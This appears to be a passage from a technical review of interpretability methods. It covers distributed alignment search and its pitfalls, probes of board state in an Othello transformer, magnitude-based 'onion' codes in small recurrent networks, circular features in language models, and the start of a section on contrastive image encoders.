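DAS can miss an alignment that exists. On the 16-neuron equality network, it scored 1.00 when it aligned both equalities but only 0.90 when it aligned the left one alone, with the same eight dimensions. If both searches used the same trained network, the left half of the successful rotation would have scored close to 1.00 by itself, so the lower score must come from the search. Wu and colleagues warn that a failed search doesn't prove that structure is missing, since the encoding may be nonlinear or the experimenter may have tested the wrong algorithm.

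The network's own errors can also lower IIA. On prices that Alpaca misjudged, the IIA of the two-check algorithm fell to 0.71. The algorithm always gives the correct answer, so when a network makes mistakes, its outputs will differ from the algorithm's even if the alignment is right.

Information can also be present but unused. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example with three hidden units. For an input x, the units are (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. A linear probe can read x perfectly from the first unit, but copying that unit's value from another input never changes the output, because no weight connects the unit to it. The third unit holds the same information, and copying its value makes the output equal the other input.

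An experimenter can distinguish unused information from a wrong choice of axes by copying the whole layer's activations between two inputs that differ only in the latent. This transfers the latent however the layer encodes it. If the output doesn't change, the layer doesn't determine the answer, at least not by itself.

The choice of where to intervene matters even more in a language model, where several components may compute a latent together. GPT-2 small can complete sentences like "Mary and John had lunch, and John passed the salt to" with "Mary". One latent is whether the repeated name comes first or second. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, used DAS to find a single direction for it. The IIA was about 11 percent for the vector entering layer 8 and 69 percent for the vector leaving it. Layer 8 has twelve attention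 heads, the components that move information between words. Each head alone had an IIA of 0, and the two most important heads together stayed below 20 percent, but the output of all twelve reached about 48 percent. Someone who tested the heads only one at a time would have wrongly concluded that they didn't encode the latent.

### A swap that works through a dormant pathway

A high IIA after rotation proves that the information is present, because the source can affect the output only through the part the experimenter copied. It doesn't prove that the network normally uses that part.

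The second unit of the three-unit network is dormant, meaning it is 0 for every input but would affect the output if it changed. Makelov and colleagues swap along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the unused first unit with the dormant second one. If the base is 1 and the source is 5, the base's hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap looks perfect because it uses information from the source's first unit to change the dormant unit, which then affects the output. The third unit, which normally carries the value, is still 1.

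Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 small. The MLP in layer 8 (a small network inside the layer) has 3,072 neurons that affect the rest of the model only through a matrix with 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of their activity have no effect. The table compares swaps in this MLP with swaps in the residual stream, the running vector to which every component adds its output. It shows the percentage of the model's preference for the right name, measured in log-odds, that each swap removed. A value above 100 percent means that the average preference reversed.

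| What they swapped | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All of the MLP's neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of it that affects the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The part of it that has no effect | 0% | 0.0% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The part of it that three key attention heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

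Swapping all the neurons slightly strengthened the right answer, but swapping one direction among them removed almost half the preference for it. Removing the part of that direction that the rest of the model can't use eliminated most of this effect. That part also clearly separated the two kinds of sentence, so it is another case of information that is present but unused. In the residual stream, removing the corresponding part made little difference.

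These results come from new names and sentence templates, so overfitting doesn't explain them. Makelov and colleagues also found an even stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so success in this MLP is weak evidence about what it learned. They recommend searching in the residual stream, since all the information at a given word must pass through it, and checking which components write and read the direction.

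### The published reply

Wu and colleagues reply that "illusion" is the wrong word. They see such directions as real facts about how a network distributes information, and point out that a computation like x − x + x copies x in two equally valid ways. Makelov and colleagues had already partly conceded this, noting that rotating the hidden layer of the three-unit network makes the suspicious direction look like the genuine one. Their argument about GPT-2 instead depends on treating MLPs and attention heads as separate units. They also doubt that models often contain two strong signals that cancel exactly.

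The reply also argues that the test of removing the ineffective part would reject even the third unit, which clearly carries the value. The part of that unit's direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap along this vector changes the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. But this vector has a length of 0.45, and Makelov and colleagues rescale it to 1. Rescaling makes the output exactly 5, which removes the problem, although Wu and colleagues write that it would make the problem worse. The rescaled test still doesn't work in this network, because the suspicious direction passes it too. With a single output, every direction that affects the output has the same rescaled effective part, apart from sign. The MLP in GPT-2 has 768 outputs, so the test can distinguish directions there.

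The stronger objection is that the effect was small. The learned MLP direction flipped only 4.2 percent of answers, and Wu and colleagues would treat an IIA that low as a failure to find anything. They note that a swap can halve the log-odds without changing an answer, for instance by moving a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a task, so one that removes nearly half the preference matters. Both points are fair, but they concern different claims. Requiring a high IIA would have rejected this MLP direction, but it doesn't rule out a dormant pathway with a high IIA, such as the one in the three-unit network.

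Wu and colleagues also criticize a second experiment, on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. They recommend training on many examples and testing on others. The two sides have since come closer together. Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, is also an author of the 2024 conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

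### Swaps that produce unnatural states

A swap can also create a hidden state that no input would produce. In the "and" network, the failed swap produced (0.60, 0.94), which isn't one of the four states in the table. Swapping the first neuron from [1, 0] into [0, 1] produces (0.94, 0.94), which isn't in the table either, but the network still gives the correct answer. Swaps along the rotated axes always produce one of the four states in the table.

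The problem is common in practice. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) measured a shift away from natural states in three popular methods, including Boundless DAS on Alpaca. They also proved that taking one coordinate from one natural state and the rest from another will produce some unnatural combinations unless the natural states fill a box aligned with the axes. A shift is harmless if it has no effect on later layers, but they call it "pernicious" if it activates a pathway that natural inputs never use. In one example, adding the average difference between two classes changes the network's decision by activating a unit that is inactive for every natural input of either class.

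Grant and colleagues partly address this by adding a penalty to DAS that pulls each swapped state toward the average of natural states with the intended values. In Alpaca, a small penalty reduced the shift without lowering the IIA. They caution that a smaller shift makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) measured how well safeguards work by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off revealed which swaps depended on them. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", when the pathways acted through neurons outside their normal range, they supplied most of the effect in 81 to 100 percent of DAS's successes. This shows that DAS exploits such pathways where they exist, but it doesn't show how common they are.

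The distance between a swapped state and its nearest natural neighbor was a poor warning sign. In the pronoun task, its AUC for identifying successes that depended on a planted pathway was only 0.21 to 0.46, which is worse than chance. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) instead uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much each direction normally varies. The library flags any state with a distance above 2 and labels it pernicious if the swap has a sizable effect. Liu and Chen found this distance inconsistent across models and tasks. The threshold is also far too low for high-dimensional vectors. A typical natural state from a Gaussian with 768 dimensions has a distance of about 28, so the library would flag nearly all such states.

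In a better test, Liu and Chen make the swap, force later neurons to stay within their range in natural runs with the same answer, and measure how much of the decision disappears. The test had an AUC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. In GPT-2, nearly all of DAS's successes relied mostly on planted pathways, but adding a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers cut that share to under 5 percent.

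No single check covers every case. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining swaps with ablation (removing the component to see whether the behavior disappears), new families of prompts, and control swaps of unrelated states. New prompts are good at exposing chance findings. In an untrained copy of Alpaca's architecture, Boundless DAS reached an IIA of up to 69 percent, close to the 66 percent from always giving the most common answer, but its IIA fell to 0 when the instructions changed. In the trained model, an alignment learned for one price range kept an IIA of about 0.95 on another. But new prompts don't rule out a dormant pathway, since the MLP direction in GPT-2 also worked on them.

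In unmodified models, Liu and Chen found few suspicious cases. At most 0.8 percent of successful swaps in GPT-2 and the Pythia models depended on neurons outside their normal range. But in Qwen2.5-7B, when they prevented DAS from using the directions that carry the real signal, about 30 percent of the remaining successes on subject–verb agreement, measured at the last word of the prompt, depended on abnormal activity in later layers.

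## Board states in a transformer trained on Othello moves

Whether a network encodes a latent linearly depends partly on how the experimenter describes it. For example, researchers concluded that a transformer trained on Othello encoded the board nonlinearly. A year later, others read the board from the same network with linear probes after changing only the labels.

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change color. A disc can change color many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show what the board looks like.

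### Probes for black, white and empty squares

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move in an Othello game from the earlier ones. Each move was represented by a symbol for the square played, and the network never received the rules or a picture of the board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. The rate was still only 0.02 percent when they left out of training every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, so memorizing games can't explain the network's success.

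The latents here are the states of the 64 squares, and the code is the network's vector of 512 activations after a given layer. Linear probes that classified each square as black, white or empty had an error rate of at least 20.4 percent at every layer. Their lowest error on an untrained network was 26.7 percent, so training seemed to have added little that a linear probe could read. The error of two-layer probes fell to 1.7 percent on the trained network but stayed above 25 percent on the untrained one, so the probes weren't simply working out the board from traces of the moves.

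Li and colleagues then tested whether the network used this information. They used gradient descent to adjust the activations until the two-layer probe classified one disc as the other color, then let the network finish its computation. They compared the N legal moves on the altered board with the network's N most likely moves and counted the wrong and missing moves. The average count fell from 2.68 without the adjustment to 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game can produce, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. They concluded that the network had a causally important representation of the board, and that it appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

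### Probes for the current player's discs

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) probed the same network with different labels. It replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" for discs belonging to the player about to move and "yours" for the opponent's discs. The table shows the lowest error at any layer.

| Study | Probe | Labels | Lowest error |
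|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4% |
| Li and colleagues | Two-layer | Black, white, empty | 1.7% |
| Nanda and colleagues | Linear | Black, white, empty | 25.0% |
| Nanda and colleagues | Two-layer | Black, white, empty | 1.3% |
| Nanda and colleagues | Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 0.4% |

With the new labels, a linear probe did better than the two-layer probes had done with the old ones. (Nanda and colleagues also list accuracies of 34 to 37 percent for an untrained network. Always answering "empty" would do better than that, so these are probably error rates.)

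The new labels also made it easier to change the network's predictions. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the current player's, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the activations at every layer. The average number of wrong and missing moves fell from 2.72 to 0.10, about as low as with gradient descent. When they added the "empty" direction to erase a disc, the average fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

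Some of the network's attention heads also fit this description. Each attends only to the current player's earlier moves or only to the opponent's, so it switches between black's moves and white's every turn.

### Why color looks nonlinear

Let o be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let s be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. If black counts as 1 and white as −1, the disc's color is the product o·s.

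| Owner, o | Side to move, s | Color, o·s | o + s | Absolute value of o + s, minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mine) | 1 (black) | 1 (black) | 2 | 1 |
| 1 (mine) | −1 (white) | −1 (white) | 0 | −1 |
| −1 (yours) | 1 (black) | −1 (white) | 0 | −1 |
| −1 (yours) | −1 (white) | 1 (black) | −2 | 1 |

Suppose the code stores o and s linearly, so a linear probe can compute any sum ao + bs + k. Since o² and s² are always 1, the average of this sum times the color is

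a·mean(s) + b·mean(o) + k·mean(o·s).

If the four rows are equally common, all three means are 0. Every linear function of o and s is then uncorrelated with color, so the best linear R² is 0.

A small nonlinear decoder can do better. The last column of the table matches the color in every row, and a network can compute it as ReLU(o + s) + ReLU(−o − s) − 1, where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. The two-layer probes used ReLU hidden units, and two of these are enough for one square.

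This also explains the size of the linear probes' error. In the data from Li and colleagues, always answering "empty" gives an error of 47 percent, so 47 percent of the squares are occupied. A probe that identified every empty square but guessed the color of every disc at random would be wrong on half of the occupied squares, or 23.5 percent of all squares. The measured error was between 20.4 and 23.1 percent, depending on the layer. It may be slightly lower because the opponent has just placed a disc and captured at least one more, so the player to move tends to have fewer than half of the discs. When black is about to move, white is therefore a slightly better guess.

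The pairs (o, s) and (color, s) contain the same information, because multiplying the color by s gives o. Li and colleagues were therefore right that the network encodes color nonlinearly. But this didn't justify their conclusion about the whole board, since an equally complete description is linear in the same activations.

### Testing other descriptions

A large gap between linear and nonlinear scores therefore isn't enough to show that a latent is nonlinearly encoded. The experimenter should first run linear probes for equivalent descriptions of the latent. These can be functions of the latent alone, such as its logarithm, its square, or the sine and cosine of an angle, or combinations with a second latent, such as a product or a difference.

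The network's task often suggests which variables to try. As *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out, deciding whether a move is legal in Othello only requires knowing which discs are the player's own and which are the opponent's. If every disc changed color and the turn passed to the other player, the legal moves would stay the same. A network can therefore predict legal moves without representing black and white separately.

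Splitting the data can reveal such a combination even if the experimenter doesn't know its formula. In Othello, the experimenter would fit one linear probe for color on positions where black is about to move and another on positions where white is. Color equals o in the first group and −o in the second, so both probes should work, but with weights of opposite sign. In a single probe fitted on all positions, these opposite weights cancel out. If linear probes work within each group but not on the pooled data, the latent interacts with the variable that defines the groups. Small groups make overfitting easier, so the experimenter should compare these probes with ones fitted on random groups of the same size.

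If the model encodes none of these descriptions linearly, the encoding may be nonlinear, or the right description may be one nobody has tried.

### How much redescription is too much

We can make any encoder that loses no information linear if we are free to redefine the latents. If h is the map from latents to code, we can define new latents z̃ = h(z), and the code then equals the new latents. Even the cubing encoder is linear in this sense, because it stores the cubes of the original latents, and we can take those cubes as the new latents.

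Nanda and colleagues raise the same problem with an example from physics. Suppose a neuron in a network that models gravity represents the squared distance between two objects. It encodes squared distance linearly but distance nonlinearly, and Newton's law uses squared distance. They conclude that which description is natural may depend on the observer.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, propose limiting this freedom by requiring the experimenter to choose two classes of simple functions in advance, one for describing the world and one for reading that description from the network. They also count a world model as learned only if no equally simple function can compute it directly from the input. The definition z̃ = h(z) usually violates the first requirement, because h can be as complicated as the generator and the encoder combined.

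The "mine" and "yours" labels are simple, since they require only one multiplication, but Nanda and colleagues introduced them only after linear probes for color had failed. The steering results are therefore better evidence than the accuracy alone. A single "mine" direction changes the predictions correctly whoever is about to move. A fixed "black" direction couldn't do this if the network stores only o and s, because turning a disc black means increasing o on black's turn but decreasing it on white's.

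In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) also use Othello to show that whether an encoding counts as linear depends on the choice of feature. They argue that a claim of linear encoding is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset.

### Later work on Othello models

Newly trained networks provide a fairer test because the labels were already known. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained transformers on ordinary Othello and on variants with different rules, including one in which trapped discs disappear instead of changing color. Linear probes could read "mine", "yours" and "empty" in every game.

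One variant kept the rules but scrambled which symbol stood for which square. In a network trained on both versions, the probe directions for the two games seemed unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03. A Procrustes rotation at each layer raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for shuffled directions after the same procedure. Chawla and colleagues also tested a single rotation on new games by giving the network an ordinary game, rotating its activations at one layer, and measuring how well it predicted the corresponding moves in the scrambled version. The predictions were nearly perfect when the rotation was applied at any layer except the last, so the two versions' board representations differ by little more than a rotation.

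Yuan and Søgaard tested a wider range of architectures in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025). They trained seven language models on Othello and found that the models' internal features were very similar after linear alignment. This suggests that the models learn similar representations, but it doesn't show whether color or ownership describes them better.

The original linear probes look even weaker against a stricter baseline. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) measured how well a decoder could predict the board from who placed each disc and when, without working out later color changes. The last column below shows how much of the gap between this baseline and perfect accuracy each probe closed.

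| Probe | Labels | Baseline accuracy | Probe accuracy | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 0.80 | 0.745 | −0.30 |
| Two-layer or linear, whichever was better | Black, white, empty | 0.80 | 0.892 | 0.45 |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 0.81 | 0.986 | 0.92 |

Ignoring every color change would give an accuracy higher than 0.745, so that score isn't a partial success. A baseline linear decoder given the same information about past moves was right on only 80 percent of squares with the "mine" and "yours" labels. The new labels therefore haven't made the task trivial, which helps answer the objection about redescription.

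Probing also takes less training data with the right description of the board, which is ownership rather than color. Garg used only about 4,700 training positions per square and partly blames this for accuracies below those in earlier studies. The more flexible probes for color fell well short of the earlier 98 percent or more, while the linear probe for ownership was nearly as accurate as before.

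*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) confirms the linear result but shows that it leaves out some structure. An ordinary linear probe uses 192 separate directions, three for each square. Lee and colleagues instead gave each square a vector r and each label a vector f, and scored every combination as rᵀBf, where B is a matrix that depends linearly on the activations. With 52 numbers per square and two per label, this probe matched the linear probe's 99 percent accuracy with 58 percent as many parameters. One of the two label dimensions mainly separates empty squares from occupied ones, and the other separates the current player's discs from the opponent's. Lee and colleagues don't claim that the network computes the board this way.

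Linear probes can recover more than the board state. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) used them to separate legal moves from illegal ones and to distinguish three kinds of violation, including moves that would have been legal for the other player.

Even when the board state can be decoded from a network's activations, the network may not always depend on it. Nanda and colleagues found that late in a game, the correct legal moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete board, although changing the board representation still changes the predictions. The network may therefore have a simpler method for nearly full boards. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports that Othello models that predicted legal moves almost perfectly didn't rely on the board when they learned new tasks from small datasets. Whether a network uses the board may also depend on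 its training data. Cao and colleagues describe earlier research in which a network trained on championship games could predict a move after one opening but not after another that led to the same board.

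## Recurrent networks that store a sequence by magnitude

For the Othello board, changing the labels was enough to make the encoding linear. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes small recurrent networks in which every linear method failed, even though the information was there. A recurrent network reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps all its information about earlier tokens in a single vector, the state. Here the latents are the tokens at each position, and the code is the state after the last token.

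### The repeat task

Each input consists of up to nine random tokens from a set of 30, followed by a start signal. The network must then output the same tokens in the same order. At each output step, it receives the token it has just produced (called feedback below). Csordás and colleagues trained networks with 48 to 1,024 coordinates on a million sequences, and all of them learned the task well.

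They then froze the networks and looked for a separate linear subspace for each position, using distributed alignment search to learn the rotation. To test the subspaces, they copied the contents of randomly chosen positions from one sequence's state to another's. A swap succeeded only if the network output the whole expected sequence. They also searched for subspaces that hold pairs of neighboring tokens, because a network with feedback could use the token it has just produced to look up the next one.

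| Coordinates in the state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences repeated correctly | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Swaps of single-token subspaces | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Swaps of token-pair subspaces | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Onion interventions (explained below) | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

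Networks with 512 or more coordinates have a linear subspace for each position, and the network with 256 has one for each pair. The paper's introduction also lists 128 among the sizes with a subspace for each position, but the measured accuracy at that size was only 0.01. At 48 and 64 coordinates, both kinds of swap failed almost every time.

The networks' gates suggested another explanation. These networks are gated recurrent units (GRUs), which update the state h by

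h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_{t−1} + z_t ⊙ u_t,

where u_t is the new content, ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and the gate z_t sets how much of each coordinate to overwrite. In the network with 1,024 coordinates, individual gates close abruptly at different times, so each position ends up with its own coordinates. With 64 coordinates, all the gates close gradually and together, so each token enters the same coordinates at a smaller scale than the one before. If u_t depended only on the current token, gates of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.01 would leave three tokens in the state at scales of 0.80, 0.099 and 0.01. Csordás and colleagues call this layered sum an "onion representation".

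### Three tokens at scales 1, 0.1 and 0.01

Suppose there are three tokens, A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 0) and C = (0, 0, 1), and the state is the sum of the tokens in a sequence, with the first scaled by 1, the second by 0.1 and the third by 0.01. The sequence A, B, C gives the state (1, 0.1, 0.01), and B, A, C gives (0.1, 1, 0.01).

Suppose we now want to copy the second token of B, A, C into A, B, C. The result should be A, A, C, whose state is (1.1, 0, 0.01), so the swap has to add (0.1, −0.1, 0). But a linear swap can add only the projection of the difference between the two states onto the chosen subspace. That difference is (−0.9, 0.9, 0), which points in the opposite direction to the required change, and projection never reverses a vector. If the subspace contains this direction, the swap produces (0.1, 1, 0.01), which copies the first token as well as the second, and if the subspace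 is at right angles to it, the swap changes nothing.

Linear probes have the same difficulty, because any weighted sum of the coordinates gives the first token ten times the weight of the second and a hundred times the weight of the third. If the tokens are independent and equally likely, the highest R² a linear probe can reach is 0.99 for the first position, 0.01 for the second and 0.0001 for the third.

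A sequential decoder can read all three. It finds the largest entry, outputs that token, subtracts it at the current scale and moves to the next scale. The steps for A, A, C are as follows.

| Step | State | Token with the largest entry | Amount to subtract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.1, 0, 0.01) | A | 1 × A |
| 2 | (0.1, 0, 0.01) | A | 0.1 × A |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0.01) | C | 0.01 × C |

With feedback, a GRU receives the token it has to subtract as its next input. The method works as long as each scale is larger than all the later ones combined. If each scale is γ times the one before, γ must be below 0.5 for this to hold at any length. Csordás and colleagues built a simplified network with γ = 0.4, and all five training runs reached perfect accuracy.

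Rounding can erase information stored in a code like this. With γ = 0.4, the ninth token has a scale of 0.0007, but bf16, a common 16-bit format, can only represent numbers about 0.008 apart between 1 and 2. A coordinate in that range would lose the ninth token. The trained GRUs still learned such codes easily in this format, possibly because many coordinates hold redundant copies.

"Nonlinear" describes how a decoder has to read this code. The state itself is a weighted sum of token vectors, so it is linear in yes-or-no variables such as "A is in position 2". Superposition is linear in the same sense, but it gives each latent its own direction, whereas A in position 1 and A in position 2 differ only in length. As with Othello, redescribing the variables makes the example linear. The state holds one number for each token, and the digits of that number give the token's positions. For A, A,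 C, the first coordinate is 1.1, which means that A is in positions 1 and 2. Finding the token at a given position still requires a nonlinear decoder, because extracting a digit from a number isn't a linear operation.

### Probes on a state that contains the whole sequence

The state is the only link between the input and the output, so a network that repeats 97 percent of test sequences must have a state that determines those sequences, even if the probes fail to recover them. This makes the small GRUs a good test of the probes.

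Csordás and colleagues designed an onion probe that follows the steps in the example. A small neural network identifies the dominant token, and the probe then subtracts that token's learned vector at a learned scale. Their onion intervention uses the same idea to replace a token at position j:

h′ = h + s_j ⊙ (E[new] − E[old]), with s_j = gγ^j + βj + b.

E contains one learned vector per token, and each coordinate has its own g, γ, β and b.

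For comparison, they trained GRUs that received only padding during the output phase. Without feedback, these networks couldn't rely on receiving each token as input in order to subtract it. The table shows the results for 64 coordinates.

| Network | Linear probe | Ordinary neural-network probe | Onion probe | Swaps of token-pair subspaces | Onion interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
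| Without feedback | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.41 |

An experimenter who tried only a linear probe, a learned rotation and an ordinary nonlinear decoder on the first network would have concluded that the sequence was missing. The second network shows that these methods can succeed at this size, so the first network's small size doesn't explain their failure.

The linear probe's accuracy of 0.01 must refer to whole sequences, because guessing a single token would succeed one time in 30. Nearly all test sequences have at least four tokens, since the test set excludes training sequences and a million random examples cover almost all the shorter ones. The probe may therefore have read the first token well, as the example predicts, and still scored 0.01. Reporting accuracy by position would be a simple check for a magnitude code, which should be easiest to read at the first position and much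 harder after that.

The onion probe's only input is the state, so the sequence is a fixed function of the state, and a large enough ordinary network could compute it without feedback. Csordás and colleagues conclude that a decoder without feedback can't read an onion representation, because a GRU decoder retrained without feedback reached only 0.25. That score shows only that the decoders they tried failed to learn the function.

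The paper also suggests that small networks use magnitude because they lack room for about 300 combinations of token and position. Lack of room can't be the whole reason, since the network without feedback stored the same sequences in a mostly linear form. Feedback seems to matter at least as much, because it makes the layered code easy to read.

### How much the onion map could fit by itself

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that completely unrestricted nonlinear maps can fit any network, but the onion intervention is far more restricted. For 64 coordinates it has 2,176 learned numbers, about as many as the 2,016 free parameters of the same-sized rotation that failed. The change it makes depends only on the old token, the new token and the position, so it can't adapt to the rest of the sequence.

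The intervention can still work on some linear codes. Each coordinate has its own rate of decay, so the intervention can roughly imitate gates that close at different times. It scored 0.94 on the network with 1,024 coordinates, where linear swaps were perfect. A high score alone therefore doesn't identify the code. The onion probe is even less specific, because its accuracy was almost the same on both networks in the table above. The intervention did distinguish them, scoring 0.87 with feedback and 0.41 without.

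Csordás and colleagues also report that accuracy fell to 21 percent when they fixed γ and β at 1. As printed, the formula then becomes s_j = g + b + j, so the scale still changes linearly with position. The control therefore supports an exponential change of scale over a linear one, but it doesn't show what happens when every position has the same scale.

The intervention, the gradually closing gates and the failed linear swaps are together good evidence that the small GRUs store position mainly by magnitude. The account is incomplete, because 13 percent of interventions failed on a network that makes mistakes on only 3 percent of unmodified sequences. A later paper on natural words, *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (2026), found that a recurrent network stores the sounds of a word at decreasing scales and also rotates them systematically from one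 position to the next. A model with both scaling and rotation fitted better than one with scaling alone and needed fewer parameters. In that network, direction carries some of the position information, so linear methods may be able to recover part of it.

### Circular codes in language models

Researchers have found other curved codes in much larger models. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, showed that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. If the days are numbered α = 0 to 6, the code for a day is roughly

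(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)).

As with the earlier angle stored as a sine and a cosine, a linear probe for α does poorly (its R² on a perfect circle is only 0.66), but a linear probe for the cosine and sine recovers both exactly, which gives the day. The circle lies in a plane, so an experimenter can set the day by choosing a point in that plane. Engels and colleagues did this in the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and replaced everything outside the plane with its average across prompts so that other traces of the original day couldn't interfere. This affected the answers to questions such as "Two days from Monday is" almost as much as replacing the entire layer did. They call the feature linear in the sense that it lies in a low-dimensional subspace, and nonlinear only in the sense that one dimension isn't enough. The onion code isn't linear even in the first sense, because all its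 positions share the same subspace.

Two later studies limit what can be concluded from the circles. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and only later converting the result to February, rather than by moving around the circle of months. They used distributed alignment search to find the subspace that holds the result, which is also a linear subspace. When they copied its contents into an ordinary addition problem, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60 percent of the time.

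The other study, *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026), examines the space between the days. Engels and colleagues had noticed that "very early on Monday" lies slightly closer to Sunday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta and colleagues found that times of day shift the code by at most 6 degrees, while neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it about as much as times of day did. Moving the code halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, so they describe the circle as seven separate states.

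### The search for magnitude codes in larger models

Gupta and colleagues also found something closer to a magnitude effect. When a sentence fit two days equally well, the code stayed near one day's direction but was 21 to 27 percent closer to the center than when the day was certain. The code's length reflects how certain the day is, while its direction still identifies the day. In an onion representation, by contrast, length determines which position a token belongs to.

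No one seems to have found an onion representation in a large language model. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) knew of no pretrained language model that encodes a causal variable nonlinearly, though they count circular features as linear. The 2026 survey by Lee and colleagues lists onion representations only for GRUs. Its curved examples for larger models include circles and spirals, such as the spiral several models use for numbers in addition. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) also describes a helix that represents the number of characters in a line of text. The helix explained 69 percent of the variance in the relevant subspace for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18 percent for counts up to 300.

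Language models seem to store order differently from these recurrent networks. According to *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026), they give each fact in a list an address that depends on when the text mentions it, and these addresses form a chain of separate points. A transformer also has less need for a layered code, because it keeps a vector for every token and can attend to all the earlier ones.

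Some experiments appear to rule out magnitude codes more directly. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026), probes given only the length of a Llama, Qwen or Gemma activation vector were near chance for every concept, while scaling all the vectors to the same length hardly affected ordinary linear probes. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing only the length of a model's vectors did not affect a task about months, but changing their direction did.

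But an onion representation would pass the same tests, because its information is in the relative sizes of the layers. In the example with three tokens, the states for A, B, C and for B, A, C have exactly the same length, and dividing either state by that length keeps the ratio of 1 to 0.1 to 0.01. The stronger evidence against an onion representation is that linear probes could read the concepts in the first study, so those concepts, at least, don't need a sequential decoder. A direct search for onion representations would need a decoder that subtracts one layer at a time and a task where the model must hold several items in a single vector. Csordás and colleagues suspect that such codes could also arise in transformers, which have to fit many features into a limited number of coordinates, but they didn't test this.

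## Image encoders that discard part of the scene

The small recurrent networks had to keep the whole sequence in their states to repeat it, but many image encoders are trained to ignore part of the scene. In a common form of contrastive learning, the two related observations are altered copies of one image, for example with different crops or colors. In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) call the latents that the alterations leave unchanged "content" and the latents that they can change "style". They prove that the best possible encoder keeps all of the content and none of the style, so a low score for style should mean that the information really is missing.

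### Why the best code contains only content

The latents are z = (c, s), where c is the content and s is the style. The generator g produces two views, x = g(c, s) and x̃ = g(c, s̃), where s̃ is the altered style. The theorem assumes that g is smooth and invertible, and that every style latent has some chance of changing. The latents don't have to be independent, and content may influence style.

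The code has one coordinate for each content latent, each between 0 and 1, and training minimizes

L(f) = E‖f(x̃) − f(x)‖² − H(f(x)).

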